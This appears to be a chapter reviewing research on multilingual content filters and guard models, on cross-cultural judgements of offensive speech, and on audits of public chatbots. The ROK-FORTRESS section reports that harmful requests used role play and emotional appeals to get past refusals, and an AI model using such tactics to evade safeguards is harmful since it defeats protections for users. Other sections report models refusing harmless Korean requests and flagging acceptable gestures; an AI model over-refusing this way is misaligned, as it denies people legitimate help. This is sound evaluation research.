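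## Tests of content filters in many languages

Safety training changes how a model answers, while a content filter only labels or scores text. The company that runs the filter decides what to do with the result. Chatbot companies use filters on requests, answers or both, and social media companies use them on posts. A good Slovak filter can make up for a model that fails to refuse harmful requests in Slovak, while a bad one can block requests that the model would have answered properly. Researchers also use filters to grade chatbots, and a filter that misses harm in Yoruba makes those chatbots look safer in Yoruba than they are.

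### One threshold, two kinds of error

Suppose a filter scores each text and flags anything above 50, a threshold its developer chose using English examples. Harmless English texts score 30 on average and harmful ones 70. The scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12. The table compares English with three invented languages that have the same spread of scores. The AUC again measures how well the scores separate the two groups.

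| Language | Average score: harmless | Average score: harmful | False alarms | Misses | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30 | 70 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0.99 |
| A | 45 | 85 | 33.8% | 0.2% | 0.99 |
| B | 15 | 55 | 0.2% | 33.8% | 0.99 |
| C | 45 | 55 | 33.8% | 33.8% | 0.72 |

In language A every score is 15 points higher than in English, so the filter flags a third of harmless texts. In language B every score is 15 points lower, and the filter misses a third of harmful texts. Thresholds of 65 for A and 35 for B would bring both error rates back to 4.8%. Language C needs a better filter, because its harmful and harmless scores overlap so much that a threshold low enough to catch more harmful texts would also flag more harmless ones. A developer who looked only at averages across A and B would see 17% for both error rates and wouldn't notice that the filter flags too much in A and too little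 in B.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another guard model, offers one reason for such shifts. Even if a guard can reason in a language, its decision boundary can be in the wrong place for that language if training never tested the boundary there.

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models, labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial text as harmful and loose mode counts it as safe, so switching modes has much the same effect as moving a threshold. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores for both modes on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in many languages. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that are flagged), and a perfect score is 100. Switching the largest model from strict to loose mode lowered its F1 from 92.1 to 74.8 in English and from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic.

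The number of people affected also depends on how common harmful content is. In one test set used for *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), only 16.6% of the answers are unsafe. A filter that wrongly flags 5% of safe answers and misses 5% of unsafe ones would make about 42 false alarms and 8 misses per 1,000 answers in that set.

### What multilingual guard models cover

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model for 17 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swedish and Thai. Of the model's 1.91 million training samples, 1.47 million (77%) are machine translations of an English safety dataset and keep its labels. The rest come from real conversations with chatbots.

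People who knew the languages checked 50 samples in each. Their majority verdicts on the English and translated versions nearly always matched, with an agreement score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But individual annotators often disagreed about what was harmful, with a score of only 0.46. Translation preserved the labels well, including the disputed ones.

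PolyGuard's main test set consists of translations from the same English source, and it favours models trained on translations. A version that Kumar and colleagues trained only on translated data had an F1 of 85.0 on this test, compared with 64.7 for one trained only on real conversations. On eight outside datasets, the version trained on real conversations caught more of the unsafe texts (82.3%, compared with 79.8%), but this measure doesn't count false alarms, so a filter could do well on it by flagging too much. The finished model caught 85.3% of toxic texts in one English dataset but only 46.5% in a set of Thai tweets, although Thai is one of its training languages. The datasets may differ in difficulty as well as language.

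The Qwen team says Qwen3Guard supports up to 119 languages and dialects, but its tests cover requests in about 40 languages and answers in 17. Chinese and English make up 48.5% of the 1.19 million training samples. The team used machine translation to extend its original material to 15 more languages, so translations probably account for much of the rest. Languages outside the 13 most common in the training data together make up only 5.6% of it. For most of the 119 languages, the claimed support therefore relies on transfer from the underlying Qwen3 model.

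A filter's low scores outside English can reflect a weakness that it also has in English. According to *SingGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 95% on RTP-LX but a recall of only 29%, because it flagged too little of the non-English text. But the Qwen team reports an F1 for Llama Guard 3 of 50.0 in English and 46.6 on average across all the languages, so most of its weakness was already present in English. Its rules may treat fewer texts as harmful than RTP-LX does. WildGuard, which was trained mainly on English, has a much clearer language gap, with an F1 of 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. Newer guards still do worse in some languages. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that its model comes within 4.4 points of its English score in Arabic and the European languages, but drops to 73.9 in Thai and 64.2 in Hindi.

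### Vocabulary and function

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue that content filters rely too much on vocabulary and other surface features, which causes both false alarms and misses. They distinguish a message's vocabulary from its function, meaning what the message does. In an example similar to theirs, a stranger and an older brother both tell a 13-year-old not to mention their chats to her mother, the stranger to isolate her and the brother to keep a present a surprise. A filter that relies on vocabulary may miss the stranger's polite request for secrecy, yet flag a slur that members of a group use among themselves.

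Five open systems were tested on HateCheck, an English test suite for hate speech, and Multilingual HateCheck, which extends it to ten more languages with cases written or validated by native-speaking experts. The systems were a keyword list, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard and a version of PolyGuard. The hateful cases express contempt for a group without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The harmless cases resemble hate speech, for example by quoting it to condemn it.

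The table shows how well each system and the native speakers distinguished hateful cases from harmless ones in six of the eleven languages. The keyword list and the native speakers give yes-or-no answers, so their figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless cases they classify correctly. The other figures are AUCs, which measure how well a system ranks hateful cases above harmless ones. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

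| Language | Native speakers | Keyword list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
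| Hindi in Latin script | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 did reliably worse than native speakers. The four exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and the three guard models in French, where the standard was low because native speakers had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases as hateful.

Larger guard models helped much more in some languages than in others. In the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8B version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. The AUC gap between the best and worst language grew from 0.20 to 0.29, and PolyGuard's gap was 0.33. These results cover only two sizes of one model family and one other model, so they are weak evidence that more capable filters generally perform less evenly across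 languages.

The error rates show why researchers need to report false alarms and misses together:

| Language | Keyword list: harmless flagged | Keyword list: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 60.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Polish | 13.6% | 85.0% | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
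| Arabic | 4.3% | 100% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.0% | 100% | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The keyword list raised no false alarms in Hindi because its Hindi words are in Devanagari script, while the test cases are in Latin script, like much informal Hindi online. Anyone who looked only at false alarms would conclude that the list works best for Hindi speakers.

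The toxicity classifier behaved more like the filter in the invented example. Its typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, with a threshold of 0.5 for both. It missed 54.3% of the hateful cases in French and 24.6% in Portuguese, and it flagged 41.9% of the harmless cases in French and 57.8% in Portuguese. Separate thresholds would even out the errors but not reduce them much, since the classifier's AUC was only 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese. Strict mode doesn't solve the problem for Qwen3Guard either, since the small model flagged 78–85% of the harmless cases in ten of the languages when controversial text was counted as harmful.

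Some gap between the best and worst language will appear by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if ten languages all had a true error rate of 10%, a test with 100 cases in each would still show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points. The 8B model's gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, far above the 23.5 they would expect by chance from these test cases. But neither its gap in false alarms nor PolyGuard's was larger than they would expect by chance. They report that PolyGuard does worst in Arabic on both missed hate and false alarms. The evidence for missed hate is good, but Arabic could easily have ranked worst for false alarms by chance.

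These results look much worse than the developers' own. In the Qwen team's tests on translated chatbot answers, the 8B model had an F1 of 77.2 in Arabic and 78.4 in English. One likely reason is that a translated answer explaining how to commit a crime is easier to recognise than contempt expressed without hostile words. The task also differs. Sabadin and colleagues took guard models built to judge requests to a chatbot and tested them on statements that resemble social media posts, and a guard with a broad safety policy might reasonably flag a quotation of hate speech. A low AUC therefore doesn't prove that a system classifies by vocabulary, since poor handling of the language or a different rule could also produce one. The harmless cases resemble hate but aren't each matched with a hateful case, so the test isolates function less cleanly than true pairs would.

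All three authors disclose ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations, but they tested none of its products. Their proposed remedy, training filters to recognise a message's function, is a hypothesis that the study doesn't test, because suitable sets of grooming, coercion and scam messages don't yet exist. They acknowledge that such a filter would still have to understand each language and might need to read more of people's private conversations.

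### African and South-East Asian languages

That study covered eleven languages, none with very little data. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets in 15 African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Somali, Tigrinya, Yoruba and isiZulu. Native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral. Their knowledge also mattered for collecting the tweets, because the researchers searched by keyword and many keywords had more than one meaning. "Aboki", for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

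The study tested general language models and small classifiers, not guard models. A small classifier trained on all 15 languages had an average F1 of about 74 across the three labels, compared with 68 for GPT-4o with 20 examples in its prompt. On hateful tweets alone, the classifier did much better than GPT-4o in Hausa (72.8 against 40.8) but much worse in Yoruba (11.8 against 53.0), probably because the Yoruba dataset had only 150 hateful tweets.

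But more data didn't always produce a better filter. Nigerian Pidgin had more than twice as many training tweets as Igbo, but the classifier's F1 was 63.7 in Pidgin and 88.3 in Igbo. Native speakers also agreed less about the Pidgin tweets, which may have made them harder to learn from. However, they agreed even less about the Swahili tweets, where the classifier scored 89.5, so low agreement doesn't always lead to a low score.

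*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the HateCheck approach to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Translators worked from 655 English templates, and local experts used each country's laws to help choose which protected groups the tests should cover. For instance, the tests for the Philippines and Vietnam cover people living with HIV, but those for Indonesia don't, so both the language and the definition of hate speech vary between countries.

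Eight of the twelve general language models in the study had their lowest F1 in Tagalog, and the other four had theirs in Thai. The four whose weakest language was Thai were also the strongest overall. Their best and worst scores across the four languages differed by 6.5 to 8.8 points, compared with 9.2 to 20.2 for the other eight. OpenAI's o3, the best of them, ranged from 80.2 in Thai to 89.0 in Indonesian. The more capable models here performed more evenly across languages, whereas Sabadin and colleagues found the opposite in guard models.

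The two studies agree more closely on which texts cause trouble. Ng and colleagues found that models did worst on statements that quote or mention hate to condemn it, and also struggled with negated hateful statements. The small Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of such condemnations in the HateCheck tests. People who respond to abuse in public are therefore among those most likely to have their posts flagged.

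Further training on hate speech from social media had mixed results. One model's F1 rose by 15.7 points in Tagalog, while another's fell by 12.0 in Mandarin. Ng and colleagues suggest that the Mandarin score fell because the new examples lacked the disguised spellings used in that test.

### Dialect bias in English filters

Research on English had already shown that more data may not be enough. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that common hate-speech datasets linked features of African American English with toxicity. Classifiers trained on them were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect as offensive, according to the review by Sabadin and colleagues. That year, Davidson and colleagues also found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

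A general shortage of data can't explain this bias, since the language is English. African American English may itself be scarce in the data, but part of the error lay in the labels. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive, though the tweets were the same. Collecting more tweets with the same kind of labels would only reinforce the error.

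In later work, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on these annotators' labels would learn to flag ordinary speech by Black users and miss abuse aimed at them. Changing the filter's threshold would reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

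## What people in different countries find offensive, and whether models follow it

Annotators can disagree about what language is offensive even within the United States, and people in other countries may judge it differently. Surveys and annotation studies measure how much people differ, and tests with local material check whether models follow local norms.

### The same English posts in five countries

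*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) kept the language constant and varied the country. Its dataset, CREHate, has 1,580 English posts that people in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled as hate or not hate. An existing dataset that mostly reflects North America supplied 980 of the posts. The researchers collected the other 600 from Reddit and YouTube, 150 for each of the four countries outside North America, by searching for words that local people had listed as names for commonly targeted groups. Five people in each country labelled every post, and the majority view became that country's label.

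All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. Four agreed on another 25.5%, and the remaining 18.3% split three to two. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), which reuses the dataset, counts 365 posts that all five countries called hate. That leaves about 523 that none called hate and 692 on which they differed. Of the 1,057 posts that at least one country called hate, all five agreed on about a third.

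In CREHate, the majority labels from any two countries matched on 78.8% of posts on average. Australia and the United Kingdom agreed most, at 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least, at 74.0%. To find out how much of the disagreement came from nationality, Lee, Jung and colleagues also formed random groups of five from the 25 people who had labelled each post. Two such groups agreed on about 81% of posts. Nationality made a detectable difference, and a sizeable one between Singapore and South Africa, but much of the average disagreement would have appeared between any two small groups. The random groups mixed nationalities, so some of their disagreement may also be cultural. CREHate has only five ratings per post from each country, too few to show how often two groups of South Africans would disagree with each other.

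### What a majority label hides

One post collected for Australia complained about "special treatment" and used a slur for Aboriginal people. A majority of annotators called it hate in Australia, the United Kingdom and South Africa, but not in Singapore or the United States. A developer using only American labels would train a filter to leave the post up, while one who gave each of the five countries one vote would train it to flag the post.

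Neither label shows how many people objected. A country's label is "hate" when three, four or five of its five annotators saw hate in the post, so the three countries with that label account for 9 to 15 people. The other two account for at most 4 more. The five labels would therefore be the same whether 9 or 19 of the 25 annotators saw hate. If only 9 did, most countries would have the label "hate" even though most annotators saw none.

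Two countries can also get different labels by chance. Suppose 60% of people in each country would call a post hate. If researchers ask five people in each, the two majorities will differ 43% of the time, even though opinion is the same in both countries. If the share is 90%, the majorities will differ only 2% of the time. A split between countries on a single post is therefore weak evidence of a cultural difference unless the vote in each country is lopsided.

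Lee, Jung and colleagues examined 400 of the disputed posts and attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjective reactions, such as strong opinions on a divisive topic. Two researchers inferred these reasons from the posts, without asking the annotators why they had chosen their labels. Local knowledge also seems to matter. Pairs of countries agreed on 80.5% of the posts from the mainly North American dataset, compared with 76.2% of those collected for the other four countries.

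### People differ more than countries do

In a larger study, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight cultural regions. Each person rated about 35 English social media comments on a five-point scale from not offensive to extremely offensive. Most of the comments had nothing to do with the annotators' own countries. The researchers deliberately chose difficult comments, 4,554 in total. About half came from those that had most divided earlier annotators, and another 40% mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion.

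Average ratings ran from 0.80 in Oceania and in the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) to 1.19 in the Arab region. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender and social status. Giving half of the participants a written definition of extremely offensive language reduced the regional differences but did not remove them.

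Still, the gap of 0.39 between the highest and lowest regions is small compared with the spread of ratings within each region, which had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.5. In the statistical model, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, about eleven times as much as differences between countries (2.9%) and regions (0.7%) combined.

Culture may matter more than these figures suggest. As the paper describes the model, the country share measures whether people in a country rate comments higher or lower overall. People in one country might judge one comment much more harshly than people elsewhere do, as happens with a local slur, and another much more mildly. Their average could then be ordinary and add nothing to the 2.9%.

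Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) published the ratings as a dataset in *D3CODE* and looked at individual comments. Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned social groups. One comment complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Majorities in the Arab region, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Sinosphere and the Indian region did not. The split doesn't fit a simple division between the West and everyone else. It may also be unstable, because some comments had only three raters per region, so two people could form a majority.

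In this dataset, people from the same region also agreed little with each other. On a scale from chance (0) to perfect agreement (1), agreement was between 0.09 and 0.14 within regions, and between 0.09 and 0.11 with people from other regions. Choosing such contentious comments must have lowered both figures. Even so, at least for these comments, people within a region such as North America hardly agree more about what is offensive than people in general do.

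### Moral values as a predictor

Nationality predicts little about what people find offensive, but individual traits may predict more. Participants in this study also answered a 36-statement questionnaire about six kinds of moral concern. Two of these helped to explain the regional differences: Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination). People who scored one point above their country's average on Care, on a five-point scale, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The same difference on Purity corresponded to a 0.05-point increase.

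Davani and colleagues conclude that a person's own values matter more than the average values of their country. The evidence that personal values matter is good, although the effects are small. It is less certain that they matter more than national values. A one-point difference in a country's average Care score went with a larger difference in ratings, 0.27 points, but with only 21 countries the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant (p = 0.087). National values could therefore still have a considerable effect.

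### How severe people think online harms are

People can also agree that something is harmful but disagree about how much it matters. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam about 66 kinds of harmful content. Each participant read short descriptions of half of them, professionally translated into the main language of their country, and stated how much they would fine the person who posted the content and how much Facebook should spend on removing it immediately. The researchers rescaled each person's answers to a common range and averaged the two amounts. Each kind of content received about 100 ratings in each country.

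Countries agreed most about the top and bottom of the list. They generally put harms to children and other vulnerable people near the top, and all eight put clickbait last or second to last. They disagreed more about the middle, particularly the sale of marijuana. For 18 of the 66 items, the highest and lowest rankings were at least 33 places apart. The largest gap, 45 places, was for depictions of self-injury and the sexualisation of minors, so countries didn't agree on every item about children.

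In the American answers, severity rose by roughly 3% with each place in the ranking, so a gap of 45 places makes one item about 3.7 times as severe as the other. A conventional five-point question would have hidden much of this difference. On such a scale, Americans rated images of child exploitation only 1.9 times as upsetting as clickbait, but the amounts of money they set for those images were about 15 times as high as for clickbait.

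Jiang and colleagues emphasise disagreement and suggest adapting moderation to each country, but their figures also show a good deal of agreement. The correlation between two countries' rankings was never below 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) and reached 0.89 (India and the Philippines). They sorted the countries into five clusters, one of which paired the United States with Brazil, but the clusters were barely distinct, with a silhouette score of 0.13.

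### How recruitment and translation affect the answers

None of these samples represents a whole population. Davani and colleagues accepted only people who said they read and wrote English very well, which leaves out most of the public in Egypt or Vietnam. Jiang and colleagues surveyed people in their own languages, so a difference between Turkey and Brazil may partly come from how a description reads in Turkish and Portuguese. Studies that keep the text in English avoid that problem, but they use comments from English-speaking websites, where insults specific to Egypt or Vietnam rarely appear. They therefore probably understate how much people differ over local material.

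Differences that look cultural can also come from how participants were recruited. More than two-thirds of the Chinese participants in the 21-country study were aged 30 to 50, compared with less than half in every other country. China also had by far the lowest ratings, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected Chinese norms or an unusual sample. Their main regional results held without China. In CREHate, Singapore's labels differed most from the rest, but Singapore was also the only country where the researchers recruited through the Tictag platform.

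Together, the surveys give good evidence that people in many countries share core judgements about the worst harms, but weaker evidence about what people in any particular country find offensive beyond those. They don't settle whose norms a rule should follow, and Davani and colleagues warn against using their results to set platform policy.

### Changing the language and the setting separately

The simplest way to localise a prompt is to translate an English request and replace its names with local ones. A Korean request about a Korean ministry then differs from the original in both language and setting, so either could explain a change in the model's behaviour. Translating the request without changing the names avoids this problem but tests an unusual case, such as a Korean speaker asking about American agencies.

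*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) varied language and national setting separately, using 1,235 harmful requests about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive military or infrastructure information. Of these, 565 don't depend on a country and exist in English and Korean. Native Korean speakers prepared each of the other 670 in four versions, pairing each language with an American and a Korean setting. Three model judges compared every answer with a checklist of harmful content and gave more weight to the most dangerous items. This gives a risk score from 0 to 100, with refusals scoring 0.

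An invented set of scores for one model shows what the four versions add:

| Language | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 35 |
| Korean | 28 | 30 |

In the table, the score falls by 10 points between the original and the fully localised version, mostly because of the language. Switching the language to Korean lowers the score by 12 points in the American setting and 5 in the Korean one, an average of 8.5. Switching the setting to Korea lowers it by 5 points in English but raises it by 2 in Korean, an average fall of 1.5. A developer who tested only the translation would measure 28 instead of 30, and so slightly underestimate the risk from the localised request, which Korean users are more likely to make.

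In a test of 14 models, the average score was about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, and about 4 points lower in the Korean setting than in the American one. In English, all 14 models scored lower in the Korean setting than in the American one. For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the effect of changing the language was 7.7 and 7.0 points smaller in the Korean setting than in the American one. No other model showed a reliable difference of this kind, so for most models the effects of language and setting could simply add up.

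### Why Korean looked safer

These results contradict most translated tests, in which models are less safe outside English. One possible explanation is that the requests lost their effect in translation. Their writers had refined the English wording on models from American companies, using role play, emotional appeals and other tactics to get past refusals.

To check this, Lee, Maurya and colleagues reduced every request to one or two plain sentences. The models then complied with only 9.6% of requests on average, and the average gap between English and Korean shrank to 0.9 percentage points, but this small gap combined opposite results. Five closed models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, complied less often in Korean, by an average of 4.5 points. Five open models, including DeepSeek and Llama, complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points, which fits the familiar pattern of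 weaker safety outside English. The open models had therefore seemed safer in Korean largely because of how the original requests were written.

Some of the remaining safety came from general caution. Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, and some models refused up to about twice as many of these harmless requests in Korean as in English. Refusals weren't the whole explanation, because 12 of the 14 models still had lower risk scores in Korean when the researchers excluded refusals. That comparison is imperfect, since a model may refuse different requests in each language.

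The judges' agreement with human experts was reasonably good but uneven, with F1 scores from 0.78 to 0.86 across the four versions. When people graded a sample of 97 tasks, all five models they checked again scored lower in Korean, although the difference was statistically significant for only two. Korean is a well-resourced language, so these results are a poor guide to how models behave in Amharic or Yoruba.

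### Prompts that begin in the local language

Other Korean tests have reached the opposite conclusion about setting. According to Lee, Maurya and colleagues, the 2026 test CAGE found that prompts adapted to Korea produced more harmful answers than direct translations. KSAFE-MM, a 2026 test that includes images, also found more harmful answers when the material was specifically Korean. It adds new requests on subjects such as sensitive parts of Korean history, while ROK-FORTRESS keeps the harmful aim of each request and changes the names around it.

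The difference in method could explain much of the conflict between the results. Swapping in local names tests whether a model recognises a familiar harm in a new place, and a model that refuses to help attack an American building may well refuse when the building is Korean. Writing new requests about local harms tests whether the model's specification covers those harms at all. Oppong and colleagues' localised prompts in four African languages mostly swapped names, which may be one reason they produced nearly the same internal signals as literal translations.

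Some researchers therefore write prompts in the local language from the start. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) describes 2,951 prompts written directly in Albanian, a language with about 7.5 million speakers. The prompts cover 11 categories, including self-harm, violence, racist content, family abuse and academic pressure. They average under nine words or word pieces and imitate what a young or vulnerable person, or someone with bad intentions, might type into a chatbot. The same group has made similar datasets for Kazakh and Chinese.

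Prompts written in the local language avoid the stiff or mistaken wording of machine translation, but their results are harder to compare with English. The English versions in the Albanian set are unedited Google Translate output, so testing models on them would introduce the same translation problems in English. The set also has no matched harmless prompts, so it can't measure over-refusal. All the prompts are in Standard Albanian, while people often write insults and threats in dialect or slang. The researchers acknowledge that this could make models look safer than they are. Prompts written in the local language also don't necessarily reflect local ideas of harm, and most of the set's 11 categories would fit an English test just as well.

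*SafeWorld* (Yin and colleagues, 2024) tests models with questions based on customs and laws in 50 countries that people had checked, so the right answer can differ by country. Lee, Maurya and colleagues report that it found substantial variation between regions in what was appropriate. A translated test with a single answer key can't detect answers that are wrong only in some countries. If the key counts a refusal as correct, it does so even in countries where the thing requested is legal and ordinary.

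### One cultural default, two errors

A model that applies one country's norms everywhere can miss local insults. For example, a filter trained on American labels would miss the insult in the post about Aboriginal Australians. The model can also refuse or flag ordinary local speech, such as "aboki" used to mean "friend" in northern Nigeria.

Gestures are a convenient way to test for both errors, because the same hand sign can be friendly in one country and obscene in another. In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) collected judgements on 288 gesture-country pairs, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries. Crossed fingers, for example, mean good luck in the United States but can be offensive in Vietnam, especially to women. About five people from the surrounding region judged each pair. The researchers counted a gesture as offensive if at least three of them found it rude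 or worse, or if at least one called it hateful.

DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o made different kinds of error. DALL-E 3, an image generator, rejected only 10.7% of requests for pictures of people making gestures in countries where those gestures are offensive. GPT-4o, which classified gestures from written descriptions, recognised 87% of the offensive ones but also labelled 58% of the acceptable ones offensive. Making either system stricter or more lenient would not help it tell which gestures are offensive in which countries.

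Models defaulted to American gestures most clearly when the prompt gave only the gesture's meaning, such as wishing someone luck in a named country. In countries where the usual American gesture is offensive, DALL-E 3 drew it anyway in 84.1% of cases, and GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake in 82.8%. An image-reading version of Llama classified gestures correctly 65% of the time for the United States and 48.3% of the time for other countries.

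One annotator's vote was enough to label a gesture offensive, so some of the requests that DALL-E 3 accepted may have involved gestures that few people mind. The false alarms are harder to attribute to the scoring rule, because a gesture counted as acceptable only if no annotator had called it hateful and at most two had found it rude. Annotators came from the same region but not always from the country in question, so they could have mislabelled gestures in either direction. Developers have since released newer versions of all these systems, so the exact rates may be out of date.

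Naming a country in the prompt doesn't reliably bring a model's answers closer to the views of people there. When Lee, Jung and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on CREHate, it matched the American labels for 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean labels for 74.7%. Asking whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" changed some of the model's answers, but its agreement with the Singaporean labels fell slightly, to 73.3%.

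Toxicity filters don't always follow American norms, and they can be too strict for people in the country where their developer is based. Davani and colleagues compared their participants' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial tool for detecting toxic comments. The scores matched the majority view best in Latin America and the Arab region, and worst in Oceania and the Sinosphere. The researchers suggest that this is partly because companies recruit many of their annotators in poorer countries. They also single out the tool's low agreement with North Americans as a concern, since its main users are probably North American websites.

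## Audits of chatbots in public use

An audit of a public chatbot tests the whole product, including parts that laboratory tests usually leave out, such as content filters, the company's hidden instructions and web search. Any of these may work less well in Persian than in English.

Auditors give up a good deal of control when they test a chatbot in public use. A company can change any part of its product without telling anyone, so another team may be unable to repeat an audit a month later. They also can't switch off the chatbot's filter or search to find out whether either one is causing a difference between languages.

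### Four chatbots in English and Persian

In *Lost in Translation* (2026), the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compares English and Persian answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. It ran the test from 9 to 30 March 2026, during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The questions were about the war and Jews, and were written as if by a user who had come across conspiracy theories. Some included insults well known in Iran. A native speaker reviewed the Persian wording, and the researchers set their accounts not to draw on earlier conversations.

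ADL reports that it asked every chatbot eight questions ten times in each language and collected 800 answers, but those numbers give only 640. Ten questions would give 800, and the report quotes answers to a "Prompt 10", so its list of questions may be missing two.

Gemini 3.1 Pro translated the Persian answers into English, GPT-4.1 summarised the main points in each language, and the researchers read all the answers for recurring themes. They judged the English answers better from all four chatbots, but they did not score answers as safe or unsafe, so there are no rates to show how large the gap was or which chatbot had the largest. The translation is another weakness. If Gemini softened the Persian wording, the result would look the same as the difference ADL reports, and a native speaker checked only a random sample of 20 answers and some of those quoted in the report.

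The quoted answers differ clearly between English and Persian. When asked whether Donald Trump was a "puppet for the Jews", Grok answered in English that there was no credible evidence and that the idea echoed antisemitic conspiracy theories. In Persian it said he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense" and dwelt on the Israeli prime minister's influence over him, although in one Persian answer it also warned that the phrase could be offensive.

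Another question asked whether recent American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike". In English, Gemini called the word an antisemitic trope or refused to answer. In Persian, it discussed national interests and rarely mentioned antisemitism. ADL points out that the Persian word is a common adjective that speakers know is derogatory, and that less has been written in Persian than in English about what is wrong with it. Two of the quoted Persian answers steer the user away from explaining a state's conduct by ethnic traits, but they don't call the word antisemitic. They would pass a rule against endorsing slurs but fail one that requires the model to identify them. ADL acknowledges that it applied a Western framework for naming antisemitism.

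The English and Persian answers also differed in sourcing and in how current they were, which has nothing to do with norms. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, and its Persian answers contained none. Many English answers gave the date the war began and the number of Americans killed, while some Persian answers discussed American involvement as a future possibility. ADL doesn't know why. Such recent details most likely came from web searches, so the chatbots may have searched less often when the question was in Persian. Testing the models without their search tools would have missed this. Not all Persian answers were out of date, since Grok's quoted answers mention the 2026 war and so does one of Claude's. ADL's text attributes the answers that treated American involvement as hypothetical to Gemini, but a table in the report lists the same wording under Claude.

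ADL also has a stake in the result. Its chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, used the study to demand that companies apply their safeguards "with the same rigor in every language", according to Israel National News. ADL wrote the questions and judged the answers, and it doesn't describe any blind grading. One of the English Gemini answers it presents as better cites ADL itself as an authority. This doesn't make the quoted contrasts wrong, and the missing links are easy to count. But the general verdict that English was better in every model needs to be retested by graders who don't know which language they are reading.

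Press reports describe more dangerous errors of fact. Digital Trends, relaying an article from the news site Rest of World, reports that machine translation confused smallpox with syphilis in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. It also turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". These mistakes came from translation systems, not chatbots, and Digital Trends doesn't say whether they harmed anyone. But a chatbot with perfect refusal rates could still make the same kind of mistake, because a patient's question about antibiotics isn't a harmful request.

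### Requests to criticise governments

A model can also follow one country's restrictions when it answers a user in another. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tests for this. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and Meta funds it through a trust the company doesn't control. In March 2026, the Board sent English requests from an Australian internet address to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

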